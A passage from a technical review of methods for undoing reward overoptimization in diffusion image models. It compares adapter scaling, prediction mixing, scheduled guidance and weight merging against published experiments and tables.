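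The gap can be large when the tuned model has collapsed. Suppose that images vary along a single dimension, and that the base model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the tuned model's have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same center. At $w = 0.5$, the geometric average of the two densities is a Gaussian with inverse variance $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 100 = 50.5$, or a standard deviation of 0.14. A sampler that adds no fresh noise, such as DDIM with many small steps, ends at $\sqrt{1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$ instead, because it starts from the same noise as either model and shrinks it by the geometric mean of the two models' factors.

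In this example, the mixture keeps more than twice as much spread as the $\beta/w$ formula predicts, even though the tuned model is an exact KL optimum for some reward. A user who wants variety back would welcome the extra spread. But it also means that $w$ is uncalibrated, so when the tuned model has collapsed, $w = 0.5$ can't be relied on to reproduce a run with twice the penalty.

The other concession is that the $\beta/w$ result assumes the tuned model converged to the KL optimum, and popular training methods may have a different optimum. One such method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that grades each image against others for the same prompt. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that its optimum does not have the required form, though they mix GRPO-tuned models successfully in their image benchmarks, mostly at values of $w$ above 1. Basic DRaFT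 fits the theory even less well because it has no KL penalty, and therefore no $\beta$ to divide by $w$. For a DRaFT adapter, the theory supports only the weaker claim that mixing moves between the two models' log-densities.

### Setting the penalty at sampling time

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, arrived at the same mixing rule and gave a clearer account of its error. They start from the exact score of the KL optimum after noise has been added:

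$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x) = \nabla\log p_{\text{base},t}(x) + \nabla\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\,x_t = x\right]$$

The expectation is over the clean images $x_0$ that the base model might still reach from the noisy image $x$, so the second term is a correction that pushes $x$ toward noisy images likely to lead to high-reward clean ones. Approximating the logarithm of the average exponential by the plain average turns the correction into $\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)\,|\,x_t = x]$. This is proportional to $1/\beta$, so changing $\beta$ to $\beta/w$ multiplies the correction by $w$, as prediction mixing does.

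The approximation is good when the noisy image already determines the reward fairly well, as it does near the end of sampling. It gets worse when many outcomes are still possible, and worse still when $\beta$ is small. Cheng and colleagues warn that their method might fail if the penalty drops drastically. This is a problem for developers trying to rescue an overoptimized model, because such models usually come from training with little or no penalty.

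They tested the idea by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 at $\beta = 0.1$ on ImageReward, a learned score they used to measure how well an image fits its prompt. They compared mixtures at several values of $w$ with models retrained from scratch at $\beta/w$. The average reward of the mixtures closely followed that of the retrained models, and the images looked similar. The training prompts were 25 short descriptions of colored objects, such as "a green cup and a blue cell phone", chosen partly because training converges reliably on a set that small. The theory assumes a converged model, so this test met its assumption, but most large reward-tuning runs would not.

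This is the most direct evidence that prediction mixing can replace a sweep over KL coefficients. But mixing was compared only with retraining, not with scaling the adapter by the same $w$, which might have matched the retrained models just as closely.

### Prediction mixing against weight merging

*Diffusion Blend* does compare mixing predictions with averaging weights in another experiment, where both models are reward-tuned. Cheng and colleagues tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward and another on VILA, a score for aesthetic quality. They combined the two copies each way and scored the results on 1,000 test prompts. Each cell of the table gives the ImageReward score, then the VILA score. The "average of the ends" column gives the weighted average of the two tuned models' own scores.

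| Weight on the ImageReward model | Average of the ends | Weights averaged | Predictions mixed | Retrained on the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.07 / 0.34 | −0.20 / 0.23 | 0.05 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 / 0.15 | −0.12 / −0.04 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 / −0.04 | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.36 / −0.01 | 0.43 / −0.11 |

Mixing the predictions beat the average of the two models' scores on both measures at all three mixing ratios, and an equal mix matched retraining on the combined reward. Averaging the weights fell below the average of the two models' scores in every case. These models therefore lacked the linear mode connectivity that Wortsman and colleagues found in image classifiers. A larger experiment, with 550 training prompts about counts, positions and colors, gave the same ranking.

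Taken at face value, this result strongly favors mixing predictions, but the weight-averaged model may have done poorly because of how the adapters were merged. At equal weights, it scored close to the untuned base model, which got −0.22 and −0.14. That is roughly what one would expect if the merge had averaged the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, because each adapter's own update would then enter at a quarter of its strength instead of half. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) say in the first version of *Diffusion Blend* that they averaged the parameters of the denoising network, which fits either procedure. Averaging the products $BA$ might have done considerably better.

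The experiment also interpolates between two models tuned on different rewards, not between one tuned model and the base. These models have moved away from the base in different directions, so the straight path between their weights need not resemble the path from either one back to the base. The experiment shows that averaging weights sometimes goes badly wrong where mixing predictions does not, but it doesn't show that this happens when interpolating a single overoptimized adapter back toward the base.

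### Why early and late steps might need different treatment

The second claim comes from Jena and colleagues, who regard adapter scaling as an implicit pull of the weights toward the base model and object that it pulls equally hard at every sampling step. It makes sense to restrain all of a language model's text, because every token is part of the answer. But a diffusion model's intermediate arrays are only steps toward the final output, and different steps contribute different things to it.

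They illustrate their argument with a simple case, a dataset of a few distinct images. Adding noise in the usual way also shrinks each image toward zero, so the images move closer together while the noise around them grows. At high noise levels, the noisy versions of different images overlap completely. Sampling reverses this process, so early steps effectively determine which of many possible images will be produced, while late steps can only refine that image.

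Jena and colleagues illustrate this with numbers clustered around −1 and 1. Samples that started from a heavily noised point reached both clusters, while those that started from a lightly noised point ended in the nearer one. In an image model, the early steps roughly set the composition (pose, layout, background), and the later steps refine detail and finish.

Proponents of mixing predictions argue that an adapter scale of 0.5 is wrong both early and late in sampling. Early on, the weights still contain half of the update that steers every seed toward the same composition. Later, half of that update is missing, even though a preference for attractive finish does little harm to variety by then. They add that moving toward the base model late in sampling also pulls the image back to the base model's style, even where people plainly prefer the new one, a problem they call "reference mismatch".

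### Annealed Importance Guidance

Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, is prediction mixing with a weight that changes over the sampling steps. The name comes from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one. The mixed score is

$$\gamma(t)\,\nabla\log p_{\text{base},t} + (1-\gamma(t))\,\nabla\log p_{\text{tuned},t}, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

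Sampling runs from $t = T$ down to $t = 0$, so $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0. The weight on the tuned model, $w(t) = ((T-t)/T)^p$, rises from 0 to 1. The exponent $p$ is the user's dial:

| Progress through sampling | $w$ at $p = 1$ | $w$ at $p = 2$ | $w$ at $p = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Halfway | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Jena and colleagues tried seven values of $p$ from 1 to 5 and used $p = 2$ for their example images. They used DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), each once on PickScore and once on HPSv2, which gave four tuned models. For each one, they compared the new method with adapter scaling and with KL-penalized training at a range of strengths. The comparison took more than 149,600 images per tuned model.

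To measure variety they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared the collection with the base model's images from the same seeds. An image classifier turned each image into a list of 2,048 features, and they computed several measures from those features:

- FID compares the two collections' average features and how the features vary together. Here the reference is the base model's images, not real photographs, so the base model gets a perfect score by definition.
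- Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside the region covered by the other model's images. An image counts as covered if it is closer to some generated image than that image's tenth-nearest neighbor is.
- Spectral distance compares only how widely the images spread. It takes the eigenvalues of each collection's covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal direction, and adds up the squared differences: $\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)^2$. A second version compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so that it measures relative changes.

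Spectral distance is designed to ignore changes in the average image. If every picture becomes more painterly but the pictures still differ from one another as much as before, FID gets worse but spectral distance does not.

Annealed Importance Guidance gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than adapter scaling on both base models. Adapter scaling was competitive on FID for the PickScore models, but it had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. Shrinking the adapter may bring back the base model's general look sooner than its range of compositions, and recovering the general look improves FID but not spectral distance. If so, a developer who chooses $s$ by FID alone will tend to stop shrinking the adapter too early, at a scale where the images look natural again but still resemble one another.

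The advantage was smaller for the models tuned on HPSv2. The measurements are also statistically weak, because 2,000 images are too few to estimate a 2,048-dimensional covariance matrix. Some of the estimated eigenvalues must be zero, and many others will be unreliable. Every method compared has this problem, so the size of the differences is more doubtful than their direction.

Fidelity to the prompt, measured with CLIP, was also mostly better than under adapter scaling, except on a set of prompts asking for photographs. Jena and colleagues explain that reward tuning made images look cartoonish and that their method preserves more of that look. Because the schedule leaves the late steps to the tuned model, any flaws that reward tuning introduced in the finish of the image remain at nearly full strength. The garish colors and unnatural texture that many users complain of are often flaws of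 this kind.

They also ran a user study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. On each page, participants compared nine images from Annealed Importance Guidance with nine from the tuned model at full strength, and chose the better set for quality, variety and fit to the prompt. Participants strongly preferred Annealed Importance Guidance for variety and quality, and giving every participant equal weight made little difference. But nobody compared it with a scaled adapter, and people might also have preferred an adapter scale of 0.6 to the untreated, overoptimized model.

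The method is also limited by leaving composition to the base model, because it assumes that every composition the base model might produce has a high-reward version close by. Jena and colleagues think this usually holds for style, but not for prompts about counts or spatial relations. If the base model lays out two cats when the prompt specifies three, the late steps can hardly add another. Jena and colleagues saw large gains in quality but no significant improvement in how well images matched the prompt.

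### The reward gain that comes from the early steps

In the partial-chain experiments of Clark and colleagues, a DRaFT adapter had to act early in sampling to change the images much. This is a problem for a schedule that starts at $w = 0$ and so leaves the early steps mostly to the base model, because the steps that most need protection are also steps in which the adapter raises the reward.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *ImageReFL* with a simpler schedule, in which the base model runs for the first part of sampling and the tuned model runs for the rest. They tuned their models with ReFL, a close relative of DRaFT that computes its gradient at one randomly chosen late step. The tuned model had to run for at least half of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, and for about 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

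Their explanation is that during training the tuned model generates the whole image, even though the gradient passes through only one late step. It can therefore learn to set up a high-reward image from the beginning, leaving little to change at the end. To prevent this, ImageReFL takes a real photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate level, lets the model finish the image from there, and trains on the reward of the result. It adds the ordinary diffusion loss as a restraint and uses a standard ReFL update every fourth step. A model trained this way needed only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last 5 on SDXL.

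The table gives their results for models tuned on HPSv2.1. MPS, a different preference model, serves as a held-out reward. The last column is the average difference between images made for the same prompt, so higher values mean more varied images.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | MPS (held-out) | Variety within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | | | |
| ReFL model for all steps | 37.80 | 15.50 | 0.172 |
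| Annealed Importance Guidance | 36.07 | 14.94 | 0.231 |
| Switch after 10 of 40 steps | 36.83 | 15.45 | 0.220 |
| ImageReFL, switch after 30 | 37.00 | 15.55 | 0.220 |
| **SDXL** | | | |
| ReFL model for all steps | 39.31 | 16.36 | 0.153 |
| Annealed Importance Guidance | 37.48 | 15.71 | 0.233 |
| Switch after 20 of 40 steps | 37.02 | 16.32 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL, switch after 35 | 37.00 | 16.32 | 0.212 |

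Switching partway through barely lowered the held-out reward. The drops of 0.05 and 0.04 are smaller than the stated error of 0.10, while variety rose by more than a quarter on the smaller model and by half on SDXL. The training reward fell by more, which fits the suspicion that part of that reward did not reflect real quality. So the early steps contribute to the reward, as the adapter experiments suggest, but a developer can give up a quarter to a half of them and lose little held-out reward.

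Annealed Importance Guidance did worse than the plain switch in this comparison. On SDXL the two methods produced almost equally varied images, but the switch scored 0.61 points higher on MPS. Sorokin and colleagues fixed the guidance schedule at one setting, chosen to give about as much variety as ImageReFL, so another schedule might have closed some of the gap. Still, the result counts against the idea that gradually blending predictions is the best way to move from one model to the other.

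Twenty people also compared images from ImageReFL with images from the ReFL model running alone. ImageReFL won on variety in 69% to 77% of the comparisons, depending on the base model and reward. On attractiveness, it won in three of the four settings and narrowly lost in the fourth, with 46%. As in the study by Jena and colleagues, the voters compared it with a full-strength tuned model. Unlike the plain switch, ImageReFL requires a new training run, so it can't help someone who already has an overoptimized adapter.

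The plain switch also helps separate the two claims. Each step uses either the base model or the tuned model, so nothing is averaged. With a LoRA adapter, this means setting $s = 0$ for some steps and $s = 1$ for the others. The switch's success therefore supports changing the balance during sampling, but not mixing predictions instead of weights. Jena and colleagues compared a changing mixture of predictions with a constant scaling of weights, so their results may be due entirely to the schedule.

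### The cost of running two models

The second pass at every step roughly doubles the time per image. Cheng and colleagues measured 11.11 seconds per image for a mixture of two models and 5.46 for one model. A fair comparison should give the scaled adapter the same time per image, for instance by generating two images and keeping the better one, but none of these experiments does that.

With LoRA, mixing predictions takes little extra memory because both models share the same frozen weights. The sampler can run the network once with the adapter off and once with it on, and needs extra memory only for the adapter's small matrices. Cheng and colleagues did list the memory needed for several models as a limitation of their method. Sorokin and colleagues call the need to keep two sets of weights their main limitation, but they tuned the denoising network's own weights instead of an adapter.

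Cheng and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the second pass when mixing models tuned on different rewards, which is to pick one adapter at random at each step, with probability equal to its weight. They prove that with infinitely small steps and fresh noise this gives the same distribution as averaging the predictions. In practice it took 5.64 seconds per image, and at equal weights it scored 0.31 on ImageReward and 0.14 on VILA, against 0.27 and 0.21 for the full mixture. They rule out this shortcut for mixing a tuned model with the base because the base model's weight, $1-w$, can be negative, but that happens only when $w$ is above 1. When $w$ is between 0 and 1, which reduces the tuned model's influence, both weights are valid probabilities, and the shortcut could be applied by switching the adapter on at each step with probability $w$.

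Developers could instead apply the schedule to the adapter itself, with $s(t) = ((T-t)/T)^p$. This takes one forward pass per step and needs no second model, only a new adapter scale before each step. It would also be the natural control for Annealed Importance Guidance. If a scheduled adapter gave the same variety at the same reward, developers would have little reason to compute the second prediction.

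## The case for merging models tuned on different rewards

Scaling an adapter and mixing predictions both weaken one reward's effect by restoring some of the base model. Other researchers prefer to weaken it by adding other rewards. They tune a separate copy of the base model on each reward, then average the copies' weights into a single network. They argue that each reward model has its own flaws, so each copy picks up its own distortions, while changes that improve the image should appear in every copy. Averaging would then keep what the copies share and dilute the rest.

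A little algebra shows what this could gain over a plain retreat. Write the weight change of copy $i$ as $g + e_i$, where $g$ is the useful change common to all copies and $e_i$ is the distortion that reward $i$ caused. Shrinking one adapter gives $s\,g + s\,e_1$, so the useful part and the distortion shrink together. Averaging $N$ copies gives

$$g + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i$$

which keeps all of $g$. If the distortions have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their average has $1/\sqrt{N}$ of that length, which is 71% for two copies and 50% for four.

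Averaging shrinks the distortions much less when they resemble one another. If two distortions of equal length have cosine similarity $\rho$, their average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as long as either one, which is 95% at $\rho = 0.8$. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP and learn from people choosing between images, so diffusion models tuned on them probably share many distortions. A model tuned on a preference reward and one tuned on a reward for legible text should share fewer, but they may also have less of $g$ in common.

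### Shrinking an adapter as a merge with the base model

With LoRA adapters on a common base, any weighted average of the copies has the form

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. If they add up to less than 1, the remainder is the weight on the base model itself. With a single adapter, $\lambda_1$ is the adapter scale $s$, so shrinking an adapter is the special case of merging in which one ingredient is the untuned model. A developer can also do both, for instance by giving two adapters a weight of 0.35 each and leaving 0.3 for the base.

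The base model maximizes the objective $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, so we can think of it as a model tuned on that objective. Joint training on a weighted sum of that objective and a reward, $\mu\,r - (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}$, is ordinary KL-penalized training with $\beta = (1-\mu)/\mu$. Shrinking an adapter merges the reward-tuned model with the base model, so it relates to KL-penalized training as merging two models tuned on different rewards relates to training one model on a weighted sum of those rewards.

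Averaging $N$ adapters with equal weights also scales each one by $1/N$. If a merged model looks less distorted than a specialist, this scaling alone might explain the difference. The natural control is the specialist's adapter alone at scale $1/N$.

### Rewarded soups and its two hypotheses

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known version of this idea. The method is to tune one model per reward from the same pretrained weights, generate samples at a range of values of $\lambda$, and keep the value that the user likes best. In the later *WARP* experiments on language models, by contrast, the merged copies shared one reward. *Rewarded soups* rests on two working hypotheses.

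The first is linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues checked this property for one measure, classification accuracy. Rame and colleagues require it for every reward $R_k$ at once:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights of specialist $i$. In words, the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. This holds whenever the reward is a concave function of the weights between the specialists. For a concave quadratic reward and two specialists, the merged model beats the average by

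$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two sets of weights and $H$ measures how sharply the reward curves downward. The bonus is largest at an equal mix.

The second, more ambitious hypothesis is Pareto optimality, which holds that the merged models trace out the whole Pareto front as $\lambda$ varies. Nobody knows the true front for a large network, so Rame and colleagues compare merging with joint training on $(1-\mu)R_1 + \mu R_2$, which needs a new run for every $\mu$. If the hypothesis holds and a user's real preference is some weighted sum of the rewards, some merged model is the best attainable for that user. But if none of the rewards penalizes a flaw, no choice of $\lambda$ will correct it.

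Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic and their curvature matrices have the same principal directions. They think these assumptions are reasonable when the weights stay close together, which is more likely when the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

If the second hypothesis holds, merging may not restore variety. A merged model that is optimal for a weighted sum of rewards is a reward maximizer, and the collapse argument of Jena and colleagues applies to a weighted sum as much as to any single reward. The closer a merged model comes to that optimum, the less reason there is to expect varied images from it. Interpolating back toward the base model does not have this problem.

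Outside image generation, merging came close to joint training. Rame and colleagues tuned LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, an open language model, on pairs of rewards for summaries. They measured how far each method's best trade-offs between the two rewards fell short of an ideal point (lower is better). On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and joint training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The two methods tied on image captioning. Averaging the captioning models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights but took twice the computation. In a task of locating objects of different sizes, equal averaging only matched the starting model's performance, so merging specialists with conflicting goals can undo their training.

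### The ava and cafe experiment

For the diffusion experiment, Rame and colleagues used a model with 2.2 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 million images and similar in quality to Stable Diffusion. The two rewards were open aesthetic scorers. One, called ava, learned from the AVA dataset. The other, called cafe, learned from a mix of real-life and manga images. The procedure was simple:

1. Generate 10,000 images with the pretrained model.
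2. For each reward, discard the half of the images with the lowest scores.
3. Fine-tune 10% of the model's parameters on the remaining half, giving images with higher rewards more weight in the loss.
4. Interpolate between the two tuned models and score the results on both rewards.

The merged models' front bulged outward, as linear mode connectivity requires, and lay above the front from joint training. Tuning on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model tuned on cafe did poorly on ava. Even so, merged models with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 on the cafe model beat the ava-tuned model on both rewards.

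This looks like errors canceling, though probably not the kind of errors that reward hacking produces. A specialist that scores lower than a mixture on its own training reward has not fully maximized that reward, let alone over-optimized it. The tuning was also gentle, because the model learned from a fixed set of its own better images rather than from fresh samples scored during training. Moving the ava model 10% or 20% of the way back to the base might have produced the same gain without the cafe model, so it would help to know how that scored.

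### Merging two adapters, and what averaging the factors does

Clark and colleagues tried this with two DRaFT adapters, one trained on PickScore and the other on HPSv2. They made a grid of images, varying the scale of one adapter along each axis. The corner where both scales are zero is the base model, and along the two edges that meet there, only one adapter is scaled. The two scales need not add up to 1, and if both are 1, the model carries both full updates, so it is not a weighted average of the two specialists. Like their single-adapter series, the grid contains only images, so it does not establish whether a mixture keeps more quality or variety than either adapter would at reduced strength.

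Anyone who repeats this must decide what to average. A LoRA file stores the factors $A$ and $B$, and averaging each factor separately gives a different model from averaging the products $BA$. Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2 by 2 weight matrix:

$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\; A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\; A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

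The average of the products is

$$\tfrac12\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas multiplying the averaged factors gives

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference arises because the second product expands to $\tfrac14(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$, so each adapter's own update enters at a quarter of its strength. The two cross terms connect the input pattern one adapter detects to the output change the other makes, and these pairings did not occur in either training run.

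The factors are not even unique, since flipping the signs of both $B_1$ and $A_1$ leaves their product, and so the model, unchanged. But averaging the original factors with the flipped ones gives zero for both, so merging two identical tuned models this way returns the base model.

Weighting each factor by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ restores each adapter's own update to the right strength but leaves the cross terms. If both adapters share the same $A$, averaging the factors is correct, because $\tfrac12(B_1 + B_2)A$ is the average of the products. Averaging the products directly is the safe method, though the result can have twice the rank of either adapter. A developer can add the result to the base weights, or store it exactly by placing the two $B$ matrices side by side and stacking the two $A$ matrices, with the weights $\lambda_i$ multiplied into the $B$s.

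### MapReduce LoRA

The method of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, merges repeatedly instead of once:

1. Freeze the current model and train one fresh adapter per reward, using GRPO, in most cases with a KL penalty.
2. Average the adapters, by default with equal weights.
3. Fold the average into the model's weights.
4. Reset the adapters to zero, make the merged model the new reference for the KL penalty, and start again.

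After the first round, the penalty limits an adapter's drift only from the latest merged model, so nothing in the later rounds directly limits the total distance from the original base. A developer who may want to move back toward the original base later should keep a copy of its weights, because folding in the adapters overwrites them.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with three training rewards: GenEval, PickScore and OCR. GenEval uses an object detector to check that the requested objects appear with the right counts, colors and positions, and OCR checks the text in the image. They also scored the models on two held-out rewards, MPS and VILA. In the table, "merged once" is the rewarded soup, "joint training" is one model trained on all three sets of prompts, and the "average of specialists" rows give the mean scores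 of the three single-reward models.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | OCR | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | | | | | |
| Base | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 | 11.68 | 6.03 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.72 | 12.66 | 6.76 |
| Average of specialists | 0.79 | 22.34 | 0.77 | 12.07 | 6.29 |
| Merged once | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 | 12.13 | 6.19 |
| Joint training | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 | 12.00 | 6.11 |
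| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 | 12.25 | 6.27 |
| **FLUX.1-dev** | | | | | |
| Base | 0.67 | 22.01 | 0.57 | 12.37 | 6.63 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.70 | 23.57 | 0.72 | 12.76 | 5.51 |
| Average of specialists | 0.76 | 22.54 | 0.80 | 12.51 | 6.26 |
| Merged once | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.87 | 12.73 | 6.65 |
| Joint training | 0.88 | 22.03 | 0.93 | 12.36 | 6.51 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.89 | 22.95 | 0.96 | 12.95 | 6.57 |

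A single merge roughly satisfies linear mode connectivity, matching or beating the average of the specialists on GenEval and OCR and falling slightly short on PickScore. Weight averaging did much worse in *Diffusion Blend*, where merged models fell below the average on every score. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they average the adapters' factors or their products. Averaging the factors of three unrelated adapters would reduce each adapter's update to a ninth of its strength, which would make these scores surprising.

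The FLUX.1-dev results contain the best evidence that merging can repair overoptimization. The PickScore specialist, which trained without a KL penalty, gained on PickScore and MPS but fell on VILA from 6.63 to 5.51. A single merge brought VILA back to 6.65 and kept nearly all of the MPS gain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the PickScore specialist trained with a penalty and showed no such damage, merging lowered both held-out scores. We would also expect shrinking the PickScore adapter to a third to help an overoptimized specialist and hurt one that was not overoptimized, but Chen and colleagues did not report that control. All five measures rate images one at a time, so they would not detect a loss of variety.

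MapReduce LoRA does much better than a single merge, but part of the gap comes from extra training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the three later rounds added about as many steps as the first round had used. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared runs with the same total number of steps. Merging ten times instead of once improved GenEval by 11.8%, OCR by 10.7% and PickScore by 1.6%. Ten merges were at most about 1% better than four, so four merges give most of the benefit.

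They explain this with a proof that repeated merging converges to the optimum of the average reward, where each round is treated as maximizing a reward minus a penalty on the squared distance from that round's starting weights. The claim is only approximately right, as a model with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates. Let the rewards be $-\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $-\tfrac32(\theta+1)^2$. Their average peaks at $\theta = -0.5$. Training each specialist fully and merging once gives the midpoint of the two rewards' peaks, $\theta = 0$. Repeated rounds with the smallest penalty the proof allows settle at $\theta = -1/3$. A larger penalty shortens each round and brings the result closer to $-0.5$. In the limit of very short rounds, the procedure becomes joint training on the average reward.

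On Stable Diffusion 3.5, joint training slightly beat MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and OCR, but it barely improved PickScore on either model. Chen and colleagues attribute the small PickScore gain to the other rewards dominating the run. Training a separate adapter on each reward prevents that within a round.

Repeated merging also reduces the effect of adjusting the adapter weights afterwards. With only the GenEval and OCR adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5, shifting all the weight from one to the other moved the OCR score between 0.66 and 0.93 after the first round, but only between 0.85 and 0.95 after the third. The adapters conflicted less by then, which makes it easier to compromise between the two rewards but limits users who want strong control.

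### Training the control into the model

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) think that averaging finished models is the wrong way to get a range of compromises between rewards. Neither model was trained on a compromise, so their average isn't guaranteed to be a good one. In *ParetoSlider*, they instead give the model the desired balance as an extra input, next to the prompt. During training, they draw a random set of weights $\omega$ for each group of images, compute a separate loss for each reward, and sum the losses using those weights. At generation time, the user sets $\omega$ like a slider.

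The main test uses two competing rewards, photorealism and sketch style, on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Golan and colleagues trained one model on each reward, then either merged the models' weights or mixed their predictions using the method from *Diffusion Blend*. They also trained separate models at five fixed weightings of the two rewards. The table gives each method's photorealism and sketch scores as the weight on the sketch reward rises from 0 to 1. The scores come from evaluators not used in training.

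| Weight on sketch | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photorealism score** | | | | | | |
| ParetoSlider | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Weights merged | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Predictions mixed | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Trained separately | 0.65 | 0.12 | – | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **Sketch score** | | | | | | |
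| ParetoSlider | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Weights merged | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Predictions mixed | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained separately | 0.13 | 0.18 | – | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Linear mode connectivity fails here for photorealism, since an equal merge scores 0.13 while the two models being merged average 0.36. Most of the drop happens between weights of 0.3 and 0.45, so a user moving the slider steadily would see the images switch from photograph to sketch within a short stretch. Yet the equal merge did no worse than the model trained specifically for an equal balance, which also failed to produce an intermediate result. Merging therefore meets the standard of the second hypothesis.

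Comparing methods at the same slider position exaggerates ParetoSlider's lead, because the same position gives a different balance of sketch and photorealism scores in each method. It is fairer to compare them at the same sketch score. At 0.16, the best photorealism is 0.50 for ParetoSlider, 0.45 for mixed predictions and 0.37 for merged weights. The ranking is unchanged, but ParetoSlider's lead over mixed predictions shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. The 0.05 is also rough, because the sketch scores span only about 0.07 and the table rounds them to 0.01.

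Golan and colleagues also report hypervolume, the area of the score chart that a method's best models dominate (higher is better). Averaged over four pairs of evaluators, it was 0.072 for ParetoSlider and 0.031 for merging. Rewriting the prompt to request more or less of a sketch reached 0.041 with no reward tuning toward either style, so merging did worse than a much simpler method, at least for a trade-off that is easy to put into words.

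ParetoSlider also has weaknesses. Its photorealism score covers a narrower range than the specialists' and is still 0.16 at the sketch end. Its largest visual jump between neighboring slider positions was 0.18 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference between images. That is smaller than merging's 0.25 but much larger than prediction mixing's 0.05. The task is also an unusual test of merging because photographs and sketches are opposites, so the two specialists share few useful changes for averaging to preserve.

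In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) build control over the rewards into pretraining. They scored 16 million captioned images with seven reward models, divided each reward's scores into bins with equal numbers of images, and trained a small flow model to generate each image from its caption and its seven bins. To get a good image, the user requests the top bins. The sampler also computes a prediction for the bottom bins and steers away from it, much as in classifier-free guidance.

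This training teaches the model what existing images with high scores look like, rather than rewarding it for raising a score. The model therefore has less opportunity to find images that the reward model scores too highly, although strong guidance can still push it beyond its training data. A user who wants less of a reward requests a lower bin, since there is no tuned update to shrink.

Dufour and colleagues compared their model with models conditioned on one reward, a model with no reward input, and published generators such as FLUX.1-dev. They argue against merging only on the grounds that it needs a separate model for each reward and a new average for each mixture. The model conditioned on an aesthetic score alone reached 6.65 on that score but only 33 out of 100 on GenEval. The model conditioned on all seven rewards scored 6.28 and 57, and the model with no reward input scored 5.18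 and 52. In a version also trained on synthetic captions, lowering the requested aesthetic level from 1 to 0.625 raised GenEval from 68 to 75 and cut the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24.

Training on more rewards did not always help. Leaving out the aesthetic reward raised GenEval from 57 to 63, so the two still conflicted.

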